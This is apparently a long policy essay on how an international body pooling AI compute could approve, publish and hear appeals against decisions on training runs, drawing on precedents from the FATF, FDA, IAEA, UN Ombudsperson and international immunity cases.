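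International bodies can also grow far beyond their original purpose. The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, especially by drug traffickers. Its members added the financing of terrorism in 2001 and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012, and later extended its standards to cryptocurrencies. Each addition had a reasonable case, since it involved the same banks and checks. But the task force has only about 40 members, while around 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, so most of them had no vote on the additions. They comply partly because foreign banks become wary of countries on the task force's public lists.

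Some governments also used the task force's rules on terrorist financing as an excuse to harass charities. The task force acknowledged the problem and revised its guidance in 2023, more than twenty years after it first adopted a rule on charities. A compute pool could face the same problem if a national ministry refused a critic's workload and blamed the international safety rules.

### Which path concentrates power more?

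Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers, but argue that uncontrolled development is much worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They might gain so much economic and military power that nobody could ever remove them. The agreement would prevent this and give governments time to prepare.

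The reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its developers can control it. But the same paper argues that developers are not on track to make it controllable. If so, a race would probably kill everyone, including the few people who would otherwise hold power. The argument about concentration is therefore meant mostly for readers who think developers are more likely to control AI than the paper claims.

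It also compares the agreement only with largely unregulated development. Someone who fears control by either a few company executives or two governments with vetoes might prefer strong national regulators. Scher and colleagues would answer that national rules cannot stop a developer in another country, and that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how likely such a system is in the next few years, which cannot be settled by arguing about institutions.

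Much also depends on whether the council's members can build what they refuse to others. If nobody may train a model above the ceiling, the power to refuse does not give the reviewers a superintelligence of their own. They could still favour some companies and harm others, but that is less dangerous than owning the most capable system in the world. If the United States and China approved an exception for a joint project, the pool could concentrate power as badly as the race it was supposed to stop. A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring many more states to agree to any exception above the ceiling.

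### Networks and second reviewers

Komaitis prefers a network of institutes to a single authority, and the network would follow the example of internet security. After the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, organisations set up their own response teams. In 1990 they created a forum to share what they learned. AI institutes could likewise warn each other about weaknesses they find and make their tests comparable, so that an evaluation in Nairobi would be useful in London.

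No institute in such a network could stop a system everywhere. This removes the fear of a world licensing authority, but a developer could move to the country with the weakest institute. A dangerous model cannot be recalled once people have copied its parameters, unlike a network, which response teams can repair after an attack. Komaitis also wants the institutes to be accredited before they handle frontier systems. If governments later allowed chips to be used only for work that an accredited institute had tested, whoever accredited the institutes would have much of the power he wants to avoid.

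The voluntary safety accord that Trump and several AI companies signed in September avoids licensing another way, by letting each company choose its own auditor. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises this approach but notes that the accord does not settle when and on what grounds the government may intervene. Auditors who want to be hired again also have a reason to be lenient.

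A pool could instead have two review offices. Suppose that each refuses 20 per cent of safe runs and approves 5 per cent of dangerous ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Safe runs refused | Dangerous runs approved |
|---|---|---|
| One office decides | 20% | 5% |
| Either of two offices can approve | 4% | 9.75% |
| Both offices must approve | 36% | 0.25% |

It would make sense to require both approvals for the largest runs and only one for a run like the hospital's. Two offices that used the same tests would often make the same mistakes, so a second approval would help less than it might appear. To avoid this, the offices would need different staff and budgets, and probably different methods.

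### Limits on the mandate

The agreement by Scher and colleagues has no expiry date. Its members would review it every three years and could raise objections then, but only the Executive Council could amend it, by consensus.

A sunset clause would end the body's powers on a set date unless members renewed them. This would be risky for the core limit on training, since one government could refuse to renew it and then start a race, or demand trade concessions in return for its vote. A sunset clause would work better for additions to the body's powers. If reviewers began to license a new kind of research, their power to do so could lapse after two years unless two thirds of the members renewed it. Members who liked the body's growth might still keep renewing these powers. The Financial Action Task Force's members renewed its fixed-term mandate for thirty years, then made it permanent in 2019.

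The falling ceiling needs a different rule. The council could decide which level of ability is too dangerous, and the staff could lower the ceiling only in proportion to measured improvements in algorithms. To measure these, the staff could train a model to the same test scores every year and record how much compute it took. If one year's model needed half as much as the last, the ceiling would halve. The council should also set a minimum that only an amendment could lower, such as the 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP that one H100 can perform in a month. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the ceiling would reach this minimum in about six years. Members would then have to decide openly whether to extend the controls to very small computers.

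A closed list of reasons for refusal would protect against political review. Anthropic has presented US lawmakers with a draft bill that contains such a list. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the loss of human control over the AI. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the suspension, and no other department could order one, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

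Under this list, officials could not block a model for its views on diversity or the Communist Party. But a company that the law would regulate wrote the bill, and the standard for blocking a model is high. That standard would also fit training runs badly, because a model that does not exist yet can hardly pose an imminent risk. A compute pool could keep the closed list of harms and drop the word "imminent", as long as reviewers had to explain how the proposed model might cause one of them. Since nobody can predict every danger, members would need a way to add new harms, preferably by a large majority.

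A closed list would achieve little if the reviewers also allocated compute, because they could approve a model they disliked and then give it a tenth of the chips it needs. A separate allocation committee could also withhold chips from models it disliked, so it should have to follow published criteria. With the two tasks separated, the reviewers would still be a licensing authority for the largest systems, but they would have fewer ways to use a licence for purposes other than safety.

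## Should approvals and refusals be published?

A closed list of reasons for refusal restrains reviewers only if someone outside the office can check which reasons they used. Publishing every decision in full would be the simplest way to allow this, but it would reveal applicants' methods for their training runs, and a detailed explanation of why a model is dangerous may help someone build it.

### What a decision record would contain

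If the reviewers approved the Nairobi hospital's lung model, their record would name the hospital, describe the model's purpose, the size of the training run and the techniques used, and give the vote and the reasons for the decision.

| Item | Who gains if the body publishes it | Who may be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Rivals and journalists looking for favouritism | Companies with unannounced projects; dissidents; owners of models that thieves would want |
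| Purpose | People the model will affect; teams planning similar work | Companies whose rivals learn their plans; armed forces |
| Size | Researchers who track AI progress; states checking that the limits apply to everyone | Developers whose rivals can work out their costs |
| Technique | Other developers, who can copy it | The developer that invented it; the public, if it is dangerous |
| Vote | Citizens who want to know what their government did | Small states that a large one might punish |
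| Reasons | Later applicants, who learn what the reviewers expect | Applicants whose mistakes become public; the public, if the reasons explain how to do harm |

An exact size gives away more than it seems to. If the hospital later says that its model has 8 billion parameters, anyone who knows that the run took 4.8 × 10²² FLOP can calculate the amount of training data:

4.8 × 10²² ÷ (6 × 8 × 10⁹) = 10¹² tokens.

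A hospital may not mind if others can work out how much data it trained on, but a company would. If the body published only that the run used between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, a rival could tell only that the training data was between 0.2 and 2 trillion tokens. The public could still see that the run needed approval.

Publishing each state's vote would let a large government check whether a small one it had threatened obeyed. The 43 states that abstained on José Bustani's dismissal might have voted differently in secret. But if individual votes stay secret permanently, Kenyans cannot find out whether their government voted against their hospital. The body could publish the totals immediately and each state's vote a few years later.

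### When a refusal helps the wrong people

Publishing the reason for a refusal can reveal dangerous information. Suppose a team asks to train a protein model on a particular combination of virus data, and the reviewers refuse because a small test version could predict which mutations would defeat a vaccine. Publishing that reason would tell everyone which data to combine. Even a refusal published without a reason can be informative. If the reviewers keep a new algorithm off the list of approved techniques because it is ten times more efficient, every developer who reads the decision learns that the algorithm works.

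Approvals are usually safer to publish than refusals, because the reviewers have judged those runs acceptable. But anyone checking for discrimination needs to see the refusals too.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would let the technical body share summaries of its tests on new models. According to MIRI, the details stay secret unless the Director-General considers releasing them necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from advanced AI. This rule protects dangerous findings well, but it would not allow a release just to show that the staff had tested a model badly. The Director-General also runs the staff whose mistakes a release might expose.

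The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a state that attacks a data centre to explain its reasons publicly, but its article on training doesn't require inspectors to give written reasons for a refusal.

Arms control offers a precedent for sharing information only between governments. Scher and colleagues point out that in the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union used a classified agreement to exchange the locations of their declared strategic arms. That was enough for two governments that wanted to check on each other, but a similar arrangement would not help a Kenyan hospital that suspected both of them of favouring their own companies.

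### What other authorities publish

The IAEA keeps most of the detailed information it collects about nuclear plants confidential, but it publishes its overall conclusions every year, including whether it found signs that states had diverted nuclear material. An approving body could similarly report that it had found no undeclared chip clusters in Kenya without saying where the declared ones were. But conclusions about whole countries would not show whether the body had treated any particular applicant fairly.

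Governments that license exports often publish totals. Britain's quarterly statistics, for example, give the number of licences granted and refused for each destination. Readers can see from totals that a government has become stricter towards a country, but they can learn little about who benefits. The public learned about the US chip approvals for Tencent from a congressional committee's report.

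US patent law goes furthest towards secrecy. If the head of an interested government agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent (Federal Register, 2025). The order also bars the inventor from revealing the invention (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). It lasts one year, but the government can renew it.

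Invention secrecy orders usually stay in effect from year to year. At the end of fiscal 2016, 5,680 were in effect. Over the next year officials lifted 28, fewer than one in 200, and imposed 132 new ones, 39 of them on private inventors whose work the government had no property interest in (Federation of American Scientists, 2017). A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* gives more recent but unofficial figures of 6,543 orders in total and 18 on private inventors in fiscal 2025.

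The orders on private inventors might violate the US constitution's protection of free speech, but as of 2013 nobody seemed to have challenged one in court (Federation of American Scientists, 2013). Opposition to a decision is hard to organise when the people affected are not allowed to describe it.

An approving body could easily develop the same habit, because an official who renews a secret runs no risk, while one who releases it might be blamed for the consequences. Secrecy should therefore end on a set date unless someone outside the original review team gives a written reason to extend it. The American totals came out under the Freedom of Information Act, but national laws of that kind generally do not cover international organisations, so the treaty should also require the body to publish the number of secret decisions.

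### The FDA's refusal letters

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recently tried being much more open. When it cannot approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. It traditionally kept these letters confidential while a drug remained unapproved, and let companies describe them as they liked.

In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 refusal letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases mentioned only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, or 14 per cent, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. When the agency had asked for a new clinical trial, companies did not disclose this about 40 per cent of the time, according to the FDA. An AI company would have the same temptation, and could tell investors that paperwork had delayed its new model when reviewers had found that the model might help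 someone make a weapon.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters declining to approve drugs. As Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*, this changed less than it appeared to, because the drugs had since won approval and most of the letters were already public. The bigger change came in September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. It removed trade secrets but left in the companies' names. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA releasing CRLs for unapproved drugs and biologics*, roughly two dozen of the letters seem to have been the first public sign that the company had applied.

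Investors mostly liked the FDA's policy of publishing drug rejection letters, but some companies did not. Capricor said that the FDA had not warned it before publishing its letter and had misinterpreted its data, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the agency, through a law firm, to notify companies before publishing a letter and give them ten days to object, according to BioSpace's *FDA freezes CRL trove as ‘radical transparency’ push hits speedbump*.

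The petition also complained that one letter had given competitors a "roadmap" to approval. The FDA partly intends this, because it wants drug developers to stop repeating each other's mistakes. Such guidance would often be welcome in AI as well. If the reviewers approved a Brazilian lung model after the team removed virology papers from its training data, the Nairobi hospital could do the same before applying. Publishing a decision becomes a problem when it reveals a valuable method or shows dishonest applicants what to leave out of their applications.

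The FDA stopped posting new rejection letters in April and confirmed the pause in July. It then released 14 more within days, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause* (2026). On 2 October, the agency said in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) that it was committed to being as forthcoming as possible about its decisions. Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency appeared to have paused the releases again by 12 November.

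Part of the trouble is legal, because the agency began publishing before changing its regulations, which treat the existence of an application as confidential. It has since proposed a new rule and asked Congress for explicit authority. An approving body could avoid this problem by making publication a condition of applying from the start.

Redaction is the more practical problem. In BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026), Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said the agency had earlier considered letting companies check the redactions but lacked the staff. An employee who let a secret through might have faced criminal charges. The FDA eventually published its rejections without giving companies that chance. An approving body should budget for redaction and give applicants about ten days to point out trade secrets. Some applicants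 will dispute the reviewers' reasoning, as Capricor did, so the body could print their replies next to the decision.

### Approval rates by nationality

Statistics reveal fewer secrets than individual decisions, but they can easily mislead. Suppose that American and Chinese developers each submit 100 applications a year for two years, and that reviewers approve small runs more readily than large ones. The American results are the same in both years.

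| Applicants | Small runs approved | Large runs approved | All runs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, each year | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 78% |
| Chinese, first year | 36 of 40 (90%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 54% |
| Chinese, second year | 77 of 95 (81%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 78% |

If Chinese and American applicants had identical approval rates for runs of the same size in the first year, the overall Chinese approval rate could still be much lower. This would happen if large runs were approved less often and made up more of the Chinese applications. Beijing could then complain that Chinese applicants succeeded far less often than American ones, even though runs of the same size had been treated alike.

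In the second year, Chinese applicants were approved less often than American applicants for both small and large runs. Their overall approval rate matched the American one only because they had almost stopped applying for large runs, perhaps expecting a refusal. Anyone who looked only at the overall rates would conclude that the reviewers were fair.

This still doesn't prove bias. One approval out of five is too few to mean much. For the small runs, the typical size of a chance difference between the two groups (the standard error) is

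√(0.85 × 0.15 × (1/80 + 1/95)) ≈ 0.054,

or 5.4 percentage points, where 0.85 is the approval rate for both groups together. The actual gap of nine points is about 1.7 times as large. If the reviewers treated both groups alike, a gap at least this big would still appear in about one year in ten. If the same figures came up four years running, the odds would fall to about one in a thousand, and the reviewers would have some explaining to do.

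Even then, Chinese applicants might have submitted weaker safety cases. An auditor could test this by removing every sign of nationality from a random sample of old applications and giving them to new reviewers. If those reviewers approved Chinese applications as often as American ones, the original reviewers were probably biased. This would be much better evidence of bias than the approval rates, although reviewers would easily recognise some applicants.

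The figures would also have to include withdrawn applications and the time each decision took. Otherwise, officials could improve their record by persuading applicants to withdraw before a refusal, or by never deciding. When a country has very few applicants, its statistics can reveal what happened to one of them. If a hospital submitted Kenya's only application and the table showed a Kenyan approval rate of zero, everyone who knew about the hospital's plans would know that the reviewers had refused it. The body could combine countries with fewer than, say, five applications into regions.

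### Publishing in stages

The body has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Europe's drug regulator releases a short document about a refusal on the Friday after the meeting where it decides. It publishes the full documentation two weeks after the European Commission's final decision, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills News.

An approving body could publish a summary of its decision on the hospital's run within a week. It would name the hospital, describe the model in a sentence, give the size as a range and say whether the reviewers approved the run. If they refused, it would normally state which item on the closed list they relied on. The hospital should get fuller reasons straight away, since it could hardly appeal without them. Dissidents could appear under a pseudonym, and military workloads only in the totals.

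The full text, without trade secrets, could follow a year later. The delay would protect a company's plans until they mattered less, but a description of a dangerous method would become more useful to a criminal as the method became cheaper to run. At the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that Scher and colleagues cite, a harmful run that costs $1 million today would cost about $37,000 in three years. Reviewers should be able to keep such passages secret for much longer, with regular checks on whether the danger remains.

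An auditor with access to every file could make those checks and report, for example, that the reviewers had given adequate reasons in 47 of 50 secret refusals. The Director-General should not choose the auditor or be able to withhold files. The auditor would need an international team, because neither the United States nor China would trust a single person from the other country with all its own companies' methods.

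The body could publish annual statistics by state, size of run and result, along with the total compute it had approved for each large company. National figures alone might not reveal favouritism among companies from the same state. For example, an American approval rate of 78 per cent could mean that reviewers had treated all American companies alike, or that they had approved nearly everything from one of them.

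## How could a refused applicant appeal?

Even with the reviewers' full reasons, a refused applicant would need somebody with the power to overturn the decision. The hospital in Nairobi might go to an ordinary court, but the court would probably dismiss the case without considering its merits, because states usually grant international organisations immunity. National courts cannot hear cases against an organisation with immunity unless it agrees.

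### Two programmers in Darmstadt

The leading European case on immunity is *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1999. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British programmers, worked at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt from 1977, through outside companies. When their contracts ended in 1990, they sued the agency, arguing that a German law on temporary staff had made them its employees. The agency claimed immunity and German labour courts at three levels accepted the claim, so no judge decided whether the men were employees.

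The agency's council could have waived the immunity. Its rules required a waiver if immunity would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not harm the agency's interests. The council still refused, and an approving body that could choose whether to face a lawsuit would probably refuse too.

Waite and Kennedy then complained that Germany had denied them access to a court. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously disagreed. It held that immunity protects international organisations from interference by individual governments, and it gave weight to whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. They could have gone to the agency's independent Appeals Board, which had the power to decide whether they counted as staff. They could also have sought damages from the companies that had hired them out.

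An approving body would need immunity even more than a space agency does. If a Kenyan judge could order the reviewers to approve the hospital's run, an American or Chinese judge could order them to approve a much larger one. But if the body were immune and had no appeals board, the hospital would have no way to challenge a refusal. The judgment gives European governments a reason to insist on such a board, though not a very strong one, because the same court later upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, even though they had no other way to pursue their claims against it.

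### Farmers against the International Finance Corporation

The main US case concerns the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies. In 2008 it lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen sued it in Washington over pollution from the plant, relying on an internal audit that had criticised the IFC's supervision of the project.

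In *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the plaintiffs on immunity. It held, by seven votes to one, that a 1945 law gives international organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have today, which does not cover certain commercial activities. The decision reversed decades of precedent, according to Perkins and Pei (2019).

In *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a case that farmers had brought against the International Finance Corporation (IFC). IFC officials had approved the money in Washington, but the judges found that the core of the complaint was how another company had built and run a power station in India.

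The hospital would face a different obstacle. Its complaint would be about the refusal itself, so location might not be a problem if the reviewers worked in Washington. But refusing a permit looks more like a governmental act than a commercial one, and foreign governments are still immune from suits over governmental acts. A suit over the price of chip time would have a better chance.

The founders of a pool could also write wider immunity into its treaty, because the 1945 law provides only default rules. Otherwise, a US president who disliked a refusal could expose the reviewers to lawsuits, since the same law lets the president limit or withdraw an organisation's immunity.

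### A procedure for governments

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose has a dispute procedure, but only member states can use it, and only to complain about other member states. The hospital would have to persuade Kenya's government to complain. If an American inspector had withheld approval, the US government would have five days to explain why. If Kenya was not satisfied, it could ask the Executive Council to settle the matter.

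The United States could block any council finding against its own inspector, so the council would hardly be the "neutral arbitrator" that MIRI says it could be.

Even if Kenya won, the hospital might not get its approval. The council's penalties are meant for states that have built too much, and none of them forces an inspector to sign. Scher and colleagues based the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an answer, but shortened the limit to five because digital developments spread quickly. Five days is sensible when a government may be hiding a training run, but too short to settle whether a lung model is dangerous.

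### Complaints bodies that already exist

A court that cannot judge an international body can sometimes judge the governments that carry out its decisions. In 2001 a UN Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaida, and the European Union froze his assets. Kadi could not sue the Security Council, so he challenged the EU regulation. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because the EU had not given him the evidence against him or a hearing.

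If the hospital wanted to train its model in Germany, it could similarly challenge the German law that required the data centre to follow the reviewers' decisions. If the hospital won, Germany would have to choose between obeying its courts and complying with the treaty, which is a good reason for a treaty to offer a proper appeal from the start.

The Security Council created an Ombudsperson in December 2009, probably in large part because of such cases. People on what is now the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions list can petition the Ombudsperson without their government's help. The Ombudsperson questions states, talks to the petitioner and makes a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name takes effect after 60 days unless all 15 members of the sanctions committee agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council.

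According to the United Nations (2021), 65 of the 88 completed requests succeeded, removing 60 people and 28 organisations from the list. Some of these listings may have been justified when they were made, because the Ombudsperson considers whether the evidence justifies a listing now, and some petitioners may have since cut their ties with terrorists. The office is also small, and had completed 106 cases by 2024, or fewer than eight a year (United Nations, 2024).

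The World Bank's Inspection Panel, founded in 1993, hears complaints from people who think a project the Bank finances will harm them. Its three members examine whether the Bank followed its own policies. They cannot stop a project or award damages, but their reports can embarrass the Bank into changing its decision. In 1995, after the panel's first investigation, the Bank withdrew from the Arun III dam in Nepal.

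In seabed mining, a refused applicant has a clearer right to sue. If the International Seabed Authority refuses a contract to a company with a sponsoring state, the company can take the case to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The judges can find that the Authority broke its rules or misused its powers, but they cannot replace its judgement with their own. If pooled compute had a similar tribunal, the hospital could complain that the reviewers had ignored its evidence, but not simply that they had been too cautious.

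The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body was much more powerful. Only governments could use it, but its rulings became binding unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. But any member could block the appointment of new judges, because appointments needed consensus. The United States accused the judges of exceeding their powers and blocked appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear appeals. A government that loses the first stage of a dispute can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a body that has no judges.

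| Body | Who may complain | Who judges | What it can do | How well it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank Inspection Panel | People whom a project may harm | Three independent members; the Bank's board decides what to do | Report its findings | Has changed some projects, but depends on the board |
| UN Ombudsperson | People and organisations on the sanctions list | The Ombudsperson, then the sanctions committee | Recommend removal, which usually follows | 65 of 88 requests granted by 2021 |
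| Seabed Disputes Chamber | States, the Authority, contractors and sponsored applicants | Eleven judges | Rule on legality; award damages | Barely tested on refusals |
| WTO Appellate Body | Governments | Three of its seven members | Uphold, change or reverse a ruling | Decided well over 100 appeals, but none since it lost its judges |
| Scher and colleagues' procedure | Member states | The United States and China | Order monitoring or loss of hardware; call for sanctions | Never used |

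### One appeal, from refusal to ruling

Suppose the reviewers refuse the hospital's run because they think the model could help someone make a lung infection more dangerous. The hospital could appeal directly, without a fee, within 30 days. A registrar would draw three judges by lot from a standing list of 15, leaving out Kenyans and citizens of any state that had objected to the run. The judges would sit with two technical assessors, in this case a virologist and a machine-learning engineer, who would advise them but not vote.

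| Day after filing | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 | The reviewers hand over the complete file, including secret evidence |
| 21 | The assessors report, and both sides may reply |
| 30 | The judges hold a hearing |
| 45 | The judges rule and give reasons |

The assessors should be able to run tests as well as read the file. They could train a version of the lung model with a hundredth of the compute, which would take 64 H100s about four hours. If this small model already gave useful advice on infections, the reviewers would have a strong case for refusing. A model that gave no useful advice would help the hospital only a little, because the full model might still learn to give it.

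The judges should consider whether the evidence supports the refusal, as well as whether the reviewers followed their procedure. The judges could order approval for a run as small as the hospital's. For the largest runs, it would be safer to send the case back to the reviewers, with 30 days to decide again, because judges with little technical training could make a disastrous mistake. The reviewers could refuse again only on new evidence, since otherwise they could find a new objection after every defeat.

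The ruling must also give the hospital back its 27,000 chip-hours, because compensation of the kind José Bustani won would not give it a lung model. If another team has already used those hours, the hospital should get the next ones that become free.

To avoid the fate of the Appellate Body, the judges should stay in office until their successors arrive. If the member states left a post empty for six months, the remaining judges could fill it from a list of candidates that national supreme courts had drawn up. A government could still refuse to pay for the tribunal, so the tribunal's budget should come from the pool's general funds and not from separate contributions.

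### Evidence the applicant cannot see

Some refusals will rest on secret intelligence. Suppose a government tells the reviewers that one of the hospital's engineers has met a man who buys equipment for a biological weapons programme. The hospital could not defend itself if it knew nothing about the allegation, but if it knew the date and place of the meeting, it might work out who the informant was.

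The judges could tell the hospital in a summary that a member of its team had contact with a weapons buyer. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, would read the full report and argue the hospital's side in a closed hearing. Britain and Canada use special advocates in some immigration cases. However, the advocate normally cannot discuss the secret material with the client after reading it, and so would have no way to find out if the team member had met the buyer only once, at a cousin's wedding.

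Governments may also refuse to show the judges their evidence. When Kadi's case returned to the EU's highest court in 2013, the judges held that they could rely only on evidence the authorities had shown them. They found that none of the allegations against him was well enough supported. A compute tribunal should follow the same rule for runs like the hospital's. For the largest runs, it could first give the government another 30 days to find evidence it was willing to share. This would sometimes delay a harmless project, but it would be reckless to approve a very powerful model merely because a spy agency was protecting its source.

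### When can a refused run wait?

The refusal should normally stay in force during the appeal. The hospital would lose about six weeks from the day it filed, which might delay some patients' diagnoses, but it would still have its scans and code if it won.

Other applicants could not wait as long. A model that predicts where an epidemic will spread may be useless after six weeks, and so may one that a power company needs to stop a cyberattack. For these applicants, a single judge and an assessor could decide within five days whether to let the run begin under close supervision, with the parameters locked in the computing centre. The judge should weigh the likely harm from delaying the run against the likely harm from allowing it. An urgent purpose would not justify the run if the reviewers had good evidence that the model could help someone start a worse epidemic.

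Finished models that people already use need the opposite rule. If the reviewers withdrew permission for the translation service that fifty Kenyan clinics rely on, the service should keep running during the appeal unless the reviewers could show an immediate danger.

### Challenging an approval

A mistaken approval can be much harder to correct than a mistaken refusal. Scher and colleagues warn that the worst failures may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover. If a training run produced such a system, a ruling six weeks later would come too late. That fear may be exaggerated, but thieves could copy even a much weaker model and use it to design a virus, and no tribunal could recover the stolen copy.

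An applicant whose run is approved has no reason to appeal, so somebody else must be able to challenge the approval. The obvious candidates are member states and reviewers who voted against the run, people it could harm, as the World Bank allows for its projects, and the developer's own employees, who may know the most. The draft by Scher and colleagues would protect employees who report a serious risk of human extinction, cancel any contract that forbids them to speak, and offer them asylum. Their report could lead the technical body to pause an approved run, but they would not be entitled to a ruling.

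Rival companies would be tempted to use such challenges to delay each other. A judge and an assessor could therefore screen each challenge within five days and reject it unless it pointed to new evidence or a specific mistake about the danger. A missing form would not be sufficient grounds for a challenge. Companies that repeatedly made baseless challenges could be required to pay for the delays they caused.

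The largest runs should not start until 14 days after the body publishes its summary of the approval, so that there is time to object. If a challenge passed the screening, the judges could extend the delay until they ruled. Suppose each extension lasts two weeks and leaves 1,000 H100s idle at $2 an hour. It would cost

1,000 × 14 × 24 × $2 = $672,000.

If only one such challenge in twenty were justified, the pool would spend about $13.4 million for every dangerous run it stopped, which is a good price for preventing an epidemic. The cost would be much lower if the chips did other permitted work in the meantime.

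For the hospital, the same delay would waste about 21,500 chip-hours, four fifths of what its training run needs. The hospital should be able to start at once, provided the model's parameters stay at the computing centre until the time for objections has passed and the judges have dealt with any challenge. If the challenger won, the staff could delete the model before it left the centre.
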